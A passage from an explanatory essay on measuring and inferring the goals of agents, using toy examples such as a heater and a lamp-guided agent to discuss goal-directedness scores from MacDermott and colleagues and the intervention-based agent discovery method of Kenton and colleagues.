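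Comparisons between contexts need more information. When d is 10, the heater misses its target by 2.5 degrees under red and by 3.5 under blue, but it closes three quarters of the gap in both cases. The blue miss is larger because the gap is larger, so it does not show that the heater serves the blue goal less well. The blue miss is also not necessarily worse for the heater. The observer can express each miss in units of fuel, using a weight of 3 under both colours, but fuel may not be equally valuable under both. If it were twice as valuable under blue, missing the blue target would also be twice as bad, and the readings would be the same. A constant penalty for the context as a whole would not affect the readings either.

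An observer can average deviations in degrees over red and blue days if the inferred targets for both are correct and temperature is measured on the same scale. The average of −2.5 in the table means that the room is typically 2.5 degrees colder than the heater's target. To judge how much these deviations matter for the heater's goal, the observer would also have to know how their importance changes with size and how it differs between red and blue days.

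### Scores of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour is directed at any goal, without first identifying the goal. Given a utility function over some chosen variables, the method finds the most random policy that achieves each level of expected utility the agent could reach. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies with different amounts of noise. The method then picks the policy that best predicts the agent's actions. The score is how much better that policy predicts them than a uniform guess does, measured in average log-probability. If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function over those variables achieves.

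In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. A uniform guess has a log-probability of −0.69 and the best soft-optimal prediction has −0.50, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for such behaviour.

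The score depends heavily on the choice of variables, which must include the context if the goal varies with it. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about agents that receive an instruction as part of their input. The agent in the two-room house is an example (this is a derivation). If it always goes to the correct room and the lamp is red half the time, no utility function over rooms alone predicts its choice better than chance, so it scores 0. With a utility function over both lamp and room, it scores 0.69. If the lamp is red 80% of the time, a utility function over rooms alone gives a score of 0.19, and the agent looks as if it is seeking the west room but sometimes making mistakes.

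Adding variables makes a high score easier to get. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. The same happens if the observer adds a separate label for each episode. The heater gets the maximum score for a utility function of temperature and fuel, and also for one of temperature and weather, because each function makes the heater's actual pushes uniquely best. The observer therefore can't use this score to tell whether the heater is saving fuel or following a moving target.

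*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a ratio instead. It compares how likely a policy is under a more goal-directed way of generating policies with how likely it is under a less goal-directed one. In the house, an observer might compare picking one of the 16 deterministic behaviours at random with picking one of the 4 that have a goal map over rooms. The lamp agent then has a ratio of (1/4)/(1/16) = 4, and the parked robot has 0. If the more goal-directed method allows only a single target for both colours, the lamp agent also has 0. The ratio depends on whether the observer thought of goals that vary with the lamp. (These figures are derivations as well.)

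MacDermott and colleagues showed in an experiment that a high score can come from a goal other than the true one. Their agent crossed a small grid to a goal region beside a cliff, and they enlarged the region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
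| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more squares to choose from, doing well became easier, so success was weaker evidence of aiming for the region. But the agent always headed for the nearest squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those predicted its behaviour well. The heater that wants at least 20 degrees poses the same problem, because in cold weather it seems to want exactly 20. (In the first row the best-fitting score ought to be at least as high as the other. It is lower because the search algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.)

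### Would the agent adapt?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) rely on experiments rather than prediction. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow very effectively, but it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. They object to measures that consider only what a system actually does, because such measures may count the rock as an agent. Doubling the strength of the heating element was an experiment of this kind, and it could distinguish the two interpretations that fit the heater's ordinary behaviour equally well.

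Kenton and colleagues' method can also distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the heater warms the room only to stop the pipes from freezing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if heating affects the pipes only through the room's temperature, the heater scores at least as high for the temperature as for the pipes. A high score for temperature therefore doesn't show that temperature is the heater's end. Kenton and colleagues would cut the link between the temperature and the pipes, for instance by draining the pipes, and let the heater learn that the link is gone. They would then change how heating affects the room's temperature. If the heater no longer adapts to such changes, the temperature was only a means.

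The guarantee that the method finds the right agents and goals depends on the strong assumption that every agent knows about each change and responds optimally to it, which is another form of the known-planner assumption. An agent that wants 20 degrees but is slow to learn would look like a non-agent, such as a rock. MacDermott and colleagues add that somebody must label which variables describe the workings of the world and which describe single events, and that the same causal model can contain an agent under one labelling and none under another. They prefer a graded score to a verdict of agent or no agent. They concede that their score covers only the situations the agent actually meets, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. Computing the score from experiments might help, but they leave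 that to future work.

Kenton and colleagues say that an existing thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same distinction applies to the fuel-saving heater. If it recalculates its push after the rewiring, the room still settles at 17.5 degrees when d is 10. If it only follows the fixed rule a = 15 − 0.75d, the room falls to 2.5 degrees, even though the rule gives the same readings as recalculating while the wiring is intact. For the heater with the fixed rule, 20 degrees is better understood as the target of whoever chose the rule.
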